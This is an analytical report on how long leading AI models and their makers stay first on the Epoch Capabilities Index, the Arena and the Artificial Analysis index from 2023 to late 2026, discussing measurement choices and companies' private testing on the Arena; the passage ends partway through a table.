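# How long OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind stay in first place

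## What it means to lead, and how long GPT-4 did

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. OpenAI makes the GPT models and the chatbot ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini. Their competitors include Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies. But in the scores that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published in September 2026, every model to reach first place since March 2023 came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

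A common claim about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind is that a lead in AI used to last a year and now lasts weeks. The year refers to the lead held by GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Whether the claim is right depends a good deal on what counts as a lead.

The *leading model* is the released model with the highest score on a given ranking on a given day. Its *time at the top* runs from the day it takes first place to the day another model, from any company, passes it. A *company run* is an unbroken period in which one or more models from the same company hold first place. The *margin* is the difference in score between the leading model and the best model from any rival company.

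Suppose company A releases a model that takes first place on day 0. On day 60 A releases a better one, and on day 100 company B beats them both. A's first model led for 60 days and its second for 40, but A itself led for 100 days. The same history can therefore be reported as an average lead of 50 days per model or a single company lead of 100 days. If A's second model scored 140, its first 139 and B's best model at the time 137, A's margin was three points, because its older model doesn't count as a rival.

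Judging who leads requires a ranking, and three are relevant here. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch's attempt to put every model on one scale. The Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena, is a public ranking based on people's blind votes between two models' answers. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of benchmark scores. Artificial Analysis, the firm behind it, revises the index every few months.

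### How the ECI works

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. No single benchmark can show which lab leads over a period of years, because the best models get close to full marks and the test can then no longer distinguish between them. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* estimates that this tends to happen within one to three years.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch and Google DeepMind, gets around this problem by linking benchmarks through the models that have taken more than one of them. If a group of models took both an easy test and a hard one, their results show how much harder the second test is. Researchers can then compare a model that took only the easy test with a model that took only the hard one.

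Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the exact form. Each model has one unknown number, its capability C. Each benchmark has two, a difficulty D and a slope α. A logistic curve, the S-shaped curve common in statistics, connects them:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The score rises towards 100% as capability increases and falls towards zero as it decreases, at a rate set by the benchmark's slope. Epoch gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On WeirdML, which has a shallow slope of 0.08, a model that moves from 145 to 150 on the ECI should go from 49% to 59%. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, the same five points should take it from 48% to 72%. A steep benchmark is good for telling close competitors apart, but only within a narrow range of capability. Going from 20% to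 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, using only the scores and not release dates, company names or computing power. The fit described in Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* covers 59 benchmarks and 264 scored models. To be included, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near either end carry little information.

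The raw scores have no natural unit, so Epoch rescales them to set Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) at 150. Because those two scores are fixed, they have no uncertainty. Every other model gets a 90% interval, a range in which its true score plausibly lies relative to those two.

Epoch AI recalculates the index as new results arrive, and warns that this can change an old model's score even when that model's own data have not changed. Some of these results come from the developers' own reports, which may be selective. Epoch tries to reduce their influence by including its own tests and independent leaderboards. Epoch AI's *Overview* discloses that Google DeepMind paid for the method paper, though the index belongs to Epoch.

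The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* raises a more basic objection, which is that the size of a step on the ECI depends on modelling assumptions, much as the size of a step in IQ does. This is a real problem for measuring margins but a much smaller one for measuring time at the top, which depends only on which of two models ranks higher. Stretching or squeezing the scale without changing the order would leave the length of every lead unchanged.

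### GPT-4's year

Epoch AI applied the index to this question in July 2026. Its researchers took current scores and worked backwards, finding which model would have been first on each past day. GPT-4 comes out on top from its release on 14 March 2023 until 29 February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it. That is 352 days. The 17 models that led after it, up to June 2026, had a median of about seven weeks. (The end date is the one in Claude 3 Opus's version name. Epoch's table also gives a publication date of 4 March, which would make it 356 days.)

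Rivals did release models in the meantime. They just weren't very close. These are the scores from September 2026, with OpenAI's own updates included:

| Model | Company | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (original) | OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 126.19 | 120.8–130.1 |
| PaLM 2-L | Google | 17 May 2023 | 114.72 | 106.0–127.1 |
| GPT-4 (June version) | OpenAI | 13 June 2023 | 121.92 | 116.0–124.2 |
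| Claude 2 | Anthropic | 11 July 2023 | 119.51 | 113.4–123.8 |
| Claude Instant | Anthropic | 9 August 2023 | 121.07 | 114.5–123.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (first version) | OpenAI | 6 November 2023 | 125.98 | 120.9–127.4 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Google DeepMind | 13 December 2023 | 116.93 | 110.6–119.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 126.51 | 122.1–128.9 |

Before Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4's closest rival was, surprisingly, Claude Instant, Anthropic's small and cheap model, which scored about five points lower. A five-point gain corresponds to a rise from 48% to 72% on a benchmark like ARC-AGI. Gemini 1.0 Pro's interval lies entirely below GPT-4's, but the intervals for PaLM 2-L, Claude 2 and Claude Instant overlap GPT-4's, so each of those three gaps is less certain on its own. Still, it would be strange for every competitor's score to be off in the same direction.

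OpenAI's own June 2023 update to GPT-4 scored lower than the original. GPT-4 Turbo, released that November, scored only 0.21 points below the original, a negligible difference. The data published with the July study had no score for GPT-4 Turbo's first version, so it could not have counted as a successor there; only the September scores allow the comparison. Had GPT-4 Turbo scored a quarter of a point higher, the original GPT-4's time at the top would have ended on 6 November 2023, after 237 days, though OpenAI's run as a company would still have been 352 days.

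The date GPT-4's lead ended could shift just as easily. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 1.04 points in the July scores and by 0.32 in the September ones, although neither model had changed. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, 0.32 points corresponds to less than two percentage points. If a later refit puts Claude 3 Opus below GPT-4, the original GPT-4's lead lasts 392 days, until OpenAI's April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, and OpenAI's lead as a company lasts 464 days, until Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. Epoch's researchers count any increase, however small, as a change of leader, and note that a stricter rule would lengthen several leads.

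OpenAI led every other company on these scores for at least about a year. The claim that one particular model led for that whole time is less secure, because it is only just true on current numbers.

The Arena supports the first fact and contradicts the second. GPT-4 entered the ranking in its second week. *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023), by LMSYS, the research group that ran the Arena, put it first with a rating of 1274, 50 points above Anthropic's Claude-v1. The evidence was still thin, because GPT-4 and Claude-v1 had met in only 66 matches that didn't end in a tie, and Claude-v1 had won 32 of them.

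Versions of GPT-4 then held first place for about 321 days, from about 10 May 2023 until 26 March 2024, when Claude 3 Opus narrowly passed them. The figure is lower than the ECI's mainly because GPT-4 had already been out for eight weeks when the Arena first ranked it.

More than one version of GPT-4 contributed to OpenAI's 321 days in first place on the Arena. In the March 2024 ratings in Tom's Guide's *Claude takes the top spot in AI chatbot ranking*, the original GPT-4 is at 1185, far below the 1251 of GPT-4 Turbo's November version. It is also below Google's Gemini Pro, at 1203, though Tom's Guide cautions that the Arena can favour models with live internet access, as Gemini Pro had. Voters clearly preferred OpenAI's update to the original, although the two are level on the ECI. The original GPT-4 therefore lost first place on the Arena to GPT-4 Turbo some time after 6 November.

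People at the time mostly thought of the leader as a company. In *The king is dead*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) was glad that the best models now came from a company other than OpenAI, and said of GPT-4 that "it took that year for anyone else to catch up".

It is harder to say whether GPT-4's lead was the longest ever, because the public ECI doesn't score models from before 2023, for which data are sparse. Epoch's researchers think an equally long earlier lead is unlikely, but they base this on provisional scores that they describe as highly uncertain.

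### The Gemini Ultra problem

Gemini Ultra, the largest of Google's first Gemini models, might have ended GPT-4's lead before Claude 3 Opus did. Google announced it in December 2023, but an announcement alone doesn't give a model the lead. Ultra reached the public in February 2024, still before Claude 3 Opus.

Neither ranking shows whether Gemini Ultra beat GPT-4. Tom's Guide lists Ultra among the prominent models missing from the Arena that March, and Epoch's ECI data from July and September 2026 has no entry for it. The only model in the first Gemini family with an ECI score is the smaller Gemini 1.0 Pro, at 116.93, which is little evidence of what Ultra could do.

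Epoch's data has a second gap in the same month. Epoch lists a first version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, released on 15 February 2024, without a score. The earliest version that has a score, from May 2024, scored 127.17, higher than both GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. If the February version was as good, GPT-4 lost first place to Google after 338 days, and Claude 3 Opus never led on the ECI.

The missing models can only shorten GPT-4's lead, and not by much. GPT-4 led for 352 days among the models Epoch has scored. If Ultra was better than GPT-4 and came out as early as 1 February, GPT-4 still led for 324 days. That difference of four weeks is only 8% of GPT-4's lead, though it would be more than half of a typical later one.

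## How long a model stays first, and how long its maker does

In a July 2026 study, Epoch AI researcher Jaeho Lee found that GPT-4 stayed in first place for 352 days. The 17 models that led after it lasted a median of about seven weeks each. Among those, Epoch AI found the longest times at the top for OpenAI's o1 (98 days), OpenAI's o1-mini (96) and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (84), followed by OpenAI's GPT-5 (61) and o3-pro (58).

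The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had "changed hands 17 times", and took the short leads as a sign of much fiercer competition. But that count includes changes in which the leading model was replaced by another from the same company, so no rival gained. Eight of the 17 changes up to June 2026 were like this, including when OpenAI's o3-pro passed its o3.

### The sequence

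Epoch publishes only the longest leads, so most of the day counts below are this report's own calculations from Epoch's September 2026 scores, each found by subtracting one release date from the next.

| Took first place | Model | Company | ECI | Days at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 126.19 | 352 |
| 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 126.51 | 40 |
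| 9 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo (April version) | OpenAI | 127.61 | 34 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | 128.80 | 38 |
| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 130.00 | 84 |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI | 136.64 | 96 |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 142.67 | 98 |
| 25 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 144.63 | 22 |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.06 | 55 |
| 10 June 2025 | o3-pro | OpenAI | 147.51 | 58 |
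| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.00 | 61 |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.29 | 42 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 153.06 | 23 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 155.07 | 56 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 156.22 | 28 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 158.55 | 49 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.71 | 47 |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162.48 | still first on 1 September |

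The table dates Gemini 2.5 Pro to 25 March 2025, when Google released an experimental version, because the July study's figure of 98 days for o1 is consistent only with that date. Epoch's September data gives the date as 31 March. Using that date would move six days from Google to OpenAI.

This list and Lee's both have 17 models after GPT-4, but they can't be the same 17, because Lee's ends with GPT-5.5 Pro, which is sixteenth here. The lists differ by one model, which barely affects the median.

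### Are leads still getting shorter?

Recent leads are mostly no shorter than those of 2024. By 9 June 2026, other models had overtaken 16 of the 17 leading models, after a median of 48 days in first place. The median was 47.5 days for the first eight, from Claude 3 Opus to o3, and 48 days for the next eight, from o3-pro to GPT-5.5 Pro.

If you pair each of the eight earlier leads with each of the eight later ones, the earlier lead is longer in 35 of the 64 pairs. You'd expect about 32 if lead lengths hadn't changed.

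There is one piece of evidence on the other side. The average lead did fall, from 58 days in the earlier half to about 46 in the later half. That is because o1, o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the three longest leads after GPT-4, all came in the earlier half, one after another. Between March 2025 and June 2026 no model lasted more than 61 days. But then Claude Fable 5 was still first on 1 September, 84 days after its release, as long as Claude 3.5 Sonnet had managed. (A better model might already have been out by then without a score. The newest model in Epoch's September data came out on 13 August, 65 days after Fable 5.)

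Leads got shorter in one drop, right after GPT-4. Sixteen leads are too few to rule out a mild decline as well, but a continuing slide from a year to months to weeks is hard to believe.

The length of leads held steady even though progress got faster, which is a little surprising. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by 6 points a year among ordinary models, and by 14 points a year after September 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Leads would have become less than half as long if each new leader had kept beating the last by the same amount, but the margins grew. The four models that took first place between February and June 2024 each beat the previous leader by 0.3 to 1.2 points, while the next 13 did so by a median of 2.3 points.

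### Counting by company

Putting together consecutive models from the same company gives a very different picture:

| Company | First place held | Leading models | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 – February 2024 | GPT-4 | 352 |
| Anthropic | February – April 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 40 |
| OpenAI | April – June 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | 72 |
| Anthropic | June – September 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 |
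| OpenAI | September 2024 – March 2025 | o1-mini, o1 | 194 |
| Google DeepMind | March – April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 |
| OpenAI | April – November 2025 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | 216 |
| Google DeepMind | November – December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 23 |
| OpenAI | December 2025 – June 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro | 180 |

The last row covers four consecutive leads by OpenAI models. GPT-5.2 Pro took first place from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 11 December 2025 and held it for 56 days. GPT-5.3 Codex then led for 28 days, GPT-5.4 Pro for 49 and GPT-5.5 Pro for 47, until Claude Fable 5 came out. The median lead for these models was 48 days, which is typical of the period, but OpenAI as a company was in front for 180 days without a break, about half as long as GPT-4 led.

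OpenAI held first place on 1,014 of the 1,183 days between GPT-4's release and 9 June 2026, or 86%. Anthropic held it for 124 days and Google for 45. Without GPT-4's year in first place, OpenAI's share is still 80%. Each time Anthropic or Google took the lead in that period, an OpenAI model was the next to take it.

Whether leads now last "weeks" depends on the company. Google's two leads lasted about three weeks each. OpenAI's three most recent leads each lasted between six and seven months, with no clear trend. The median of all eight company leads after GPT-4 is 78 days, but it is not very informative because it falls in the wide gap between Google's short leads and OpenAI's long ones.

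OpenAI's models have such short leads partly because OpenAI keeps replacing them. Of the 13 OpenAI models that lost first place in this period, eight lost it to another OpenAI model. If a company released models half as often, its models could each stay first for longer without the company being any further ahead of its competitors.

OpenAI's long runs in first place don't depend on its "Pro" models, at least on the September scores. Five of its leading models are Pro versions, which are slower and more expensive than the standard ones. Without the Pro versions, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 would have held first place over the same two periods, of 216 and 180 days.

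xAI's Grok 4 narrowly missed first place. It was released on 9 July 2025 and scored 146.91, which was 0.15 points below o3 and 0.60 below o3-pro. If it had beaten o3-pro, xAI would have led for 29 days until GPT-5, splitting OpenAI's 216-day run into runs of 84 and 103 days.

The 180-day run was also nearly split in two. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, the same day as GPT-5.3 Codex, and in the July scores it was 0.30 points behind. If Opus 4.6 had scored higher than GPT-5.3 Codex, Anthropic would have led for the next 28 days, leaving OpenAI with runs of 56 and 96 days. By September the gap had widened to 1.24 points, so the 180-day figure now looks somewhat more reliable.

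### What tiny differences do to the count

These counts follow Epoch's rule that any increase in score makes a new leader. If a new model instead had to beat the current leader by at least one ECI point, four of the 17 changes of leader after GPT-4 would not count on the September scores: Claude 3 Opus, o3-pro, GPT-5 Pro and Claude Fable 5. The median completed lead after GPT-4 would rise only from 48 days to about 52, but o3 would lead for 113 days without o3-pro to replace it, and GPT-5 would lead for 103 without GPT-5 Pro. The typical lead of about seven weeks is therefore fairly robust, but the claim that no model since GPT-4 has led for 100 days does not hold under the stricter rule.

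Refits can do the same thing without any change of rule. The clearest case is June 2026:

| Scores from | GPT-5.5 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | Leader after 9 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | 161.29 | 161.00 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
| September 2026 | 161.71 | 162.48 | Claude Fable 5 |

Both models were already out in July. Two months later, Epoch had more data, both scores had moved, and the order had switched. Both gaps are small, and the two models' 90% intervals overlap almost completely in both sets of scores. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, a gap of 0.29 points corresponds to about 1.5 percentage points, and a gap of 0.77 to about four.

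The September order puts Fable 5 above GPT-5.5 Pro, so GPT-5.5 Pro's lead ended on 9 June after 47 days, OpenAI's run ended at 180 days, and Anthropic took first place for the third time. In the July order, GPT-5.5 Pro stayed first on 9 June, and no other model released that summer had passed it by 1 September. The closest, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, scored 161.59, which is 0.12 points below GPT-5.5 Pro. If a later refit puts GPT-5.5 Pro back above Fable 5 and changes nothing else, GPT-5.5 Pro's lead will have lasted 131 days as of 1 September, longer than any other model's since GPT-4.

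It was also unclear in June whether people could use Fable 5 at all. *DiffusionGemma breaks 1,000 tokens/second*, an edition of DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reported that Anthropic had closed access to it after US intervention. The ECI ranks models by ability, and a model's time in first place keeps counting after its company withdraws it. While Fable 5 was closed, the best model people could use would have been GPT-5.5 Pro, going by the September scores.

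The medians above leave out Fable 5 because its lead, the most recent, isn't over. Epoch can measure that lead only up to the latest data, so counting it as finished would understate its length.

### From June to December 2026

After 1 September the record is less precise because the published scores are rounded and some release dates are missing, but the order of events is still fairly clear.

Anthropic followed Fable 5 with Claude Fable 5.1. Latent Space compared Fable 5.1 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the day Astra launched, so Fable 5.1 was already out by then. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* ranked GPT-6 Astra first with 166 points, followed by Fable 5.1 with 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 162.

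Epoch had scored neither Fable 5.1 nor GPT-6 Astra by 1 September, and by 23 October GPT-6 Astra was in first place. If Epoch scored GPT-6 Astra soon after its launch, Anthropic's run lasted between 84 and 136 days. That is at least as long as Anthropic's previous longest run and far longer than either of Google's.

Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October that GPT-6 Astra now shared first place with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was just below them, tied with Fable 5.1 at 166. Fable 5.1 had been at 164 when Lee wrote, so anyone who compared Gemini's new 166 with GPT-6 Astra's old 166 would wrongly conclude that Google had caught up with the leader.

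Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November. Later that month, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) described Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models on the ECI.

Three models led during the 153 days between the releases of Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, or four if Opus 5.5's tie counts as a lead. That averages 51 or 38 days each, roughly in line with the previous two years. The pattern has changed more for companies than for models. OpenAI held first place for all but 23 days between mid-April 2025 and June 2026, but has since traded it with Anthropic. Google last led in December 2025, almost a year before Fable 5.2's release.

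## Why rankings name different leaders

In March 2026, three rankings had different models at the top. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro led the ECI, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led the Arena. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were in what *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade* called "a virtual tie".

Here are the best models of four companies at the time, with ECI scores from Epoch AI and Arena ratings from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field:

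| Company | Best ECI score | Arena rating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 158.55 (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 1,481 |
| Anthropic | 154.98 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 1,503 |
| Google | 154.61 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 1,494 |
| xAI | 152.09 (Grok 4.20) | 1,495 |

OpenAI is first of the four on one scale and last on the other. (Stanford HAI took the Arena ratings on an unstated day in March, so OpenAI's could date from just before GPT-5.4 came out on the 5th. OpenAI was first on the ECI all month either way.)

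The rankings don't all test the same models. Epoch scores GPT-5.4 Pro, but Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* has entries only for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-high, and Artificial Analysis lists only the standard GPT-5.4, at several levels of effort. This can't explain much of the disagreement in March, though. The standard GPT-5.4 scored 156.49 on the ECI, so OpenAI would still have been first without Pro, by 1.5 points instead of 3.6.

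In June 2026 the choice of version mattered more. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro were so close on the ECI that their order switched between the July and September scores. The standard GPT-5.5 was 2.4 points behind Fable 5 in July and 3.8 behind in September. A ranking that left out Pro models would have put Anthropic clearly ahead both times.

A better explanation for the different leaders in March is that the rankings measure different things. The ECI combines scores on benchmarks, many of them very hard. Arena ratings are based on which of two answers people prefer to their own questions, most of which aren't very hard. When the Arena introduced a category for expert-level prompts in November 2025, only 5.5% of prompts qualified. A model that is better than others at research mathematics therefore has few chances to gain votes for it. Artificial Analysis runs its own selection of tests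 and averages the results, so its ranking depends on which tests it picks and how much weight it gives each one.

### Arena ratings and ties

The Arena turns votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that sports and online games also use to rate players from head-to-head results. If two models have ratings A and B, then, leaving ties aside, the first should win this share of votes:

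share = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

This is the same S-shaped curve as the ECI's, but it compares a model with a rival instead of a benchmark. Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI in March 2026 means winning about 53% of votes, and its eight-point lead over xAI means winning about 51%. Even GPT-4's 50-point lead over Claude-v1 in May 2023 means winning only 57%.

Arena ratings are meaningful only relative to one another. In *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, LMArena fixed one old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114 and rated every other model relative to it. A different fixed point would shift all the ratings by the same amount. LMSYS rated the original GPT-4 at 1274 in May 2023, while Stanford HAI's history of the Arena lists it at 1322 for the same month. A record-high rating therefore can't be interpreted without the other models' ratings.

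Small differences can also be noise, so the Arena lets models share a rank, which affects who counts as the leader. When Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 in March 2024, it was two points ahead, equivalent to 50.3% of votes, and three models shared rank 1. If a shared first place counts, OpenAI kept the lead that day but no longer held it alone.

In 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* still showed ties, listing both Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a score of 1451, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, with 1446, as number one. Arena now gives each model a unique rank based on its score alone, along with a range of plausible ranks. The best rank in that range is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above the model's own.

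If one model has an interval of 1495 to 1505 and another has 1489 to 1499, the intervals overlap and either model could be first, but only the one with the higher score gets rank 1. Someone who counts days in first place from the new rank column will therefore find more changes of leader than someone who uses shared ranks, even with the same votes.

### Who has led the Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) gives exact dates for several changes at the top of the Arena. The later rows in this table come from Stanford HAI, LMArena and, for October 2026, LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a site that tracks Arena scores.

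| Date | First on the Arena |
|---|---|
| 14 November 2024 | Google (Gemini Exp 1114) |
| 20 November 2024 | OpenAI (ChatGPT-4o) |
| 21 November 2024 | Google (Gemini Exp 1121) |
| 4 March 2025 | OpenAI (GPT-4.5) and xAI (Grok 3), both on the same day |
| 25 March 2025 or soon after | Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Some time after 18 August 2025 | Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.1), tied |
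| March 2026 | Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| 28 October 2026 | Google (Gemini 4 Carbon) |

These dates are too far apart to work out how long each company led in 2025 and 2026. But they show a very different history from the ECI's, where OpenAI almost always led until June 2026. xAI, which has never led on the ECI, reached first place on the Arena.

The most striking case is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led the ECI for 22 days but was sharing first place on the Arena at least 146 days after its release, though Google had updated it by then. Stanford HAI's chart also marks GPT-5, which joined the Arena on 7 August, as a leader, so Gemini 2.5 Pro probably didn't lead for that whole time.

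### Private testing

The three changes of leader in November 2024 happened within eight days. On the ECI, OpenAI's o1-mini was first throughout, and the GPT-4o released on 20 November was more than seven points behind.

Singh and colleagues doubted that Google could have developed two leading models in one week and thought it more likely that Google had been testing several versions at once. The Arena lets companies enter unreleased models under anonymous names, and it publishes a score only for the model the company later releases. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues found 27 anonymous models from Meta and 10 from Google.

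Testing several versions of a model and releasing the one with the highest score can inflate its rating, even if nobody cheats. Every measured rating is partly luck, since it depends on which questions and voters a model happens to get. If ten versions are equally good, the one that scores highest will usually have been lucky.

To see how much luck affects scores, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

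*The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two inconsistent estimates of the advantage from its simulation. One passage puts it at about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and another at about 50 points from testing 20. I wouldn't rely on either figure, because the simulation drew ratings from a bell curve and the gain depended almost entirely on how wide the researchers made the curve. The Arena's technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, explains this problem well.

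LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also notes that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlapped, so their scores were consistent with each other.

The Arena's estimate is more believable, but 11 points is still a large gain at the top of the Arena. Anthropic led by eight points in March 2026, and Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 by only two. The estimate is for fifty versions, which is more than Singh and colleagues found from any company. Fewer versions would give a smaller gain, but it could still easily decide a close race.

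The dispute goes beyond luck, because the versions a company tests can differ in quality. LMArena considers helping companies find their best model part of a benchmark's purpose. Singh and colleagues worry that the version voters like best may not be the best at anything else. When they trained a model on Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test of Arena-style questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that votes on the Arena itself would change.

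In at least one clear case, a company tailored a model to the voters. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that the Arena described as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The version Meta released to the public scored 133.03 on the ECI, more than 11 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which makes competing models, and they began the study because the Arena seemed to show one of those models to voters too rarely. LMArena replied that any developer may test versions privately and that Cohere had tested nine in 2025.

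Private testing probably makes leads on the Arena look shorter than they should. Luck inflates a model's rating most at release, and new votes then pull the rating back towards its true level. A model can therefore take first place on release and lose it a few weeks later, even if no competitor has released anything. That adds a short lead to the record and ends the previous one early.

Since September 2025 the Arena has marked a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in after release. A careful count of time in first place could start each lead only after the Arena removes that mark. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wanted the Arena to also state how many versions each top model's maker had tested.

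The Arena's past rankings can also change, much as the ECI's do when Epoch refits it. In May 2026 the Arena began counting votes from conversations with a single model, which it had converted into comparisons, and included those collected since March. It expected scores to shift only slightly, but even a slight shift might reorder companies eight or nine points apart.

### New models and new tests

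A different problem with the Artificial Analysis index is that the firm keeps replacing tests that have become too easy with harder ones. When version 4.0 came out in January 2026, the highest score fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*, even though no model had got worse.

These are the dated rankings for 2026:

| Date | First | Next |
|---|---|---|
| January (version 4.0 launch) | GPT-5.2 (50) | Claude Opus 4.5 (49), Gemini 3 Pro (48) |
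| March | GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, about level | |
| 17 July | Claude Fable 5 (60) | GPT-5.6 Sol (59), Kimi K3 (57) |
| 4 September (version 4.2 launch) | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
| 27 October (version 5 launch) | Claude Opus 5.5 (58) | GPT-6 Astra (57), GPT-6.1 Sol (55) |
| 17 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |

A new model clearly caused the change in June. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) dates Fable 5's lead to 9 June, the day the model came out. A new model must also have caused Fable 5.2's lead, because Anthropic released Fable 5.2 after version 5 of the index was in place.

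It is harder to tell whether the two changes in between came from new models or new tests. Fable 5.1 joined the Arena on 2 September, two days before Artificial Analysis launched version 4.2. Opus 5.5 had been out for about a month when version 5 launched. Each model could have taken first place on the old tests or only on the new ones. Both are Anthropic models, so this uncertainty affects how long each model led but not how long Anthropic did.

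Changing a ranking's tests can considerably change how models compare. On 3 September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6 Astra performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol. The next day, it announced version 4.2 of its ranking, which put GPT-6 Astra four points ahead (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The firm had added two tests, one of long office projects and one of reading long documents, and dropped a science test that had become too easy.

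Google fared worse. Its Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 59 on 2 September, the same score GPT-5.6 Sol had in July. Two days later, Google ranked seventh among the companies on the index.

Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index for comparisons over time alongside version 5 of its main index. Its *AI Trends* describes the Progress Index as an estimate based on item response theory, the same family of methods as the ECI. The Progress Index is therefore better for measuring long leads than the main index, where a lead that spans two versions partly reflects a change of tests.

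Anthropic took the lead on 9 June and was first in all three rankings from July to October. If no other company led in between, its run lasted at least 140 days. GPT-6 Astra scored two points higher than Fable 5.1 on the ECI but ranked below it on the Artificial Analysis index.

Gemini 4 Carbon may then have interrupted Anthropic's run. In the scores that Artificial Analysis published on 17 November, Carbon has 60 points and Opus 5.5 has 59. Carbon was not among the results on 27 October, when Google's best model had 50 points. If Artificial Analysis scored Carbon before Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, Carbon probably led for a few days, and for 13 at most. This is an inference from the scores, whereas Carbon's first place on the Arena is on record.

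### First at what?

Version 5 of the index also shows how little an overall first place says about particular tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives the weight of each of its nine tests, and the launch announcement from Artificial Analysis (2026) gives the winners:

| Test | Task | Weight | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | 15% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) |
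| AutomationBench-AA | Automating work across business software | 5% | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 5% | Muse Wonder Full (Meta) |
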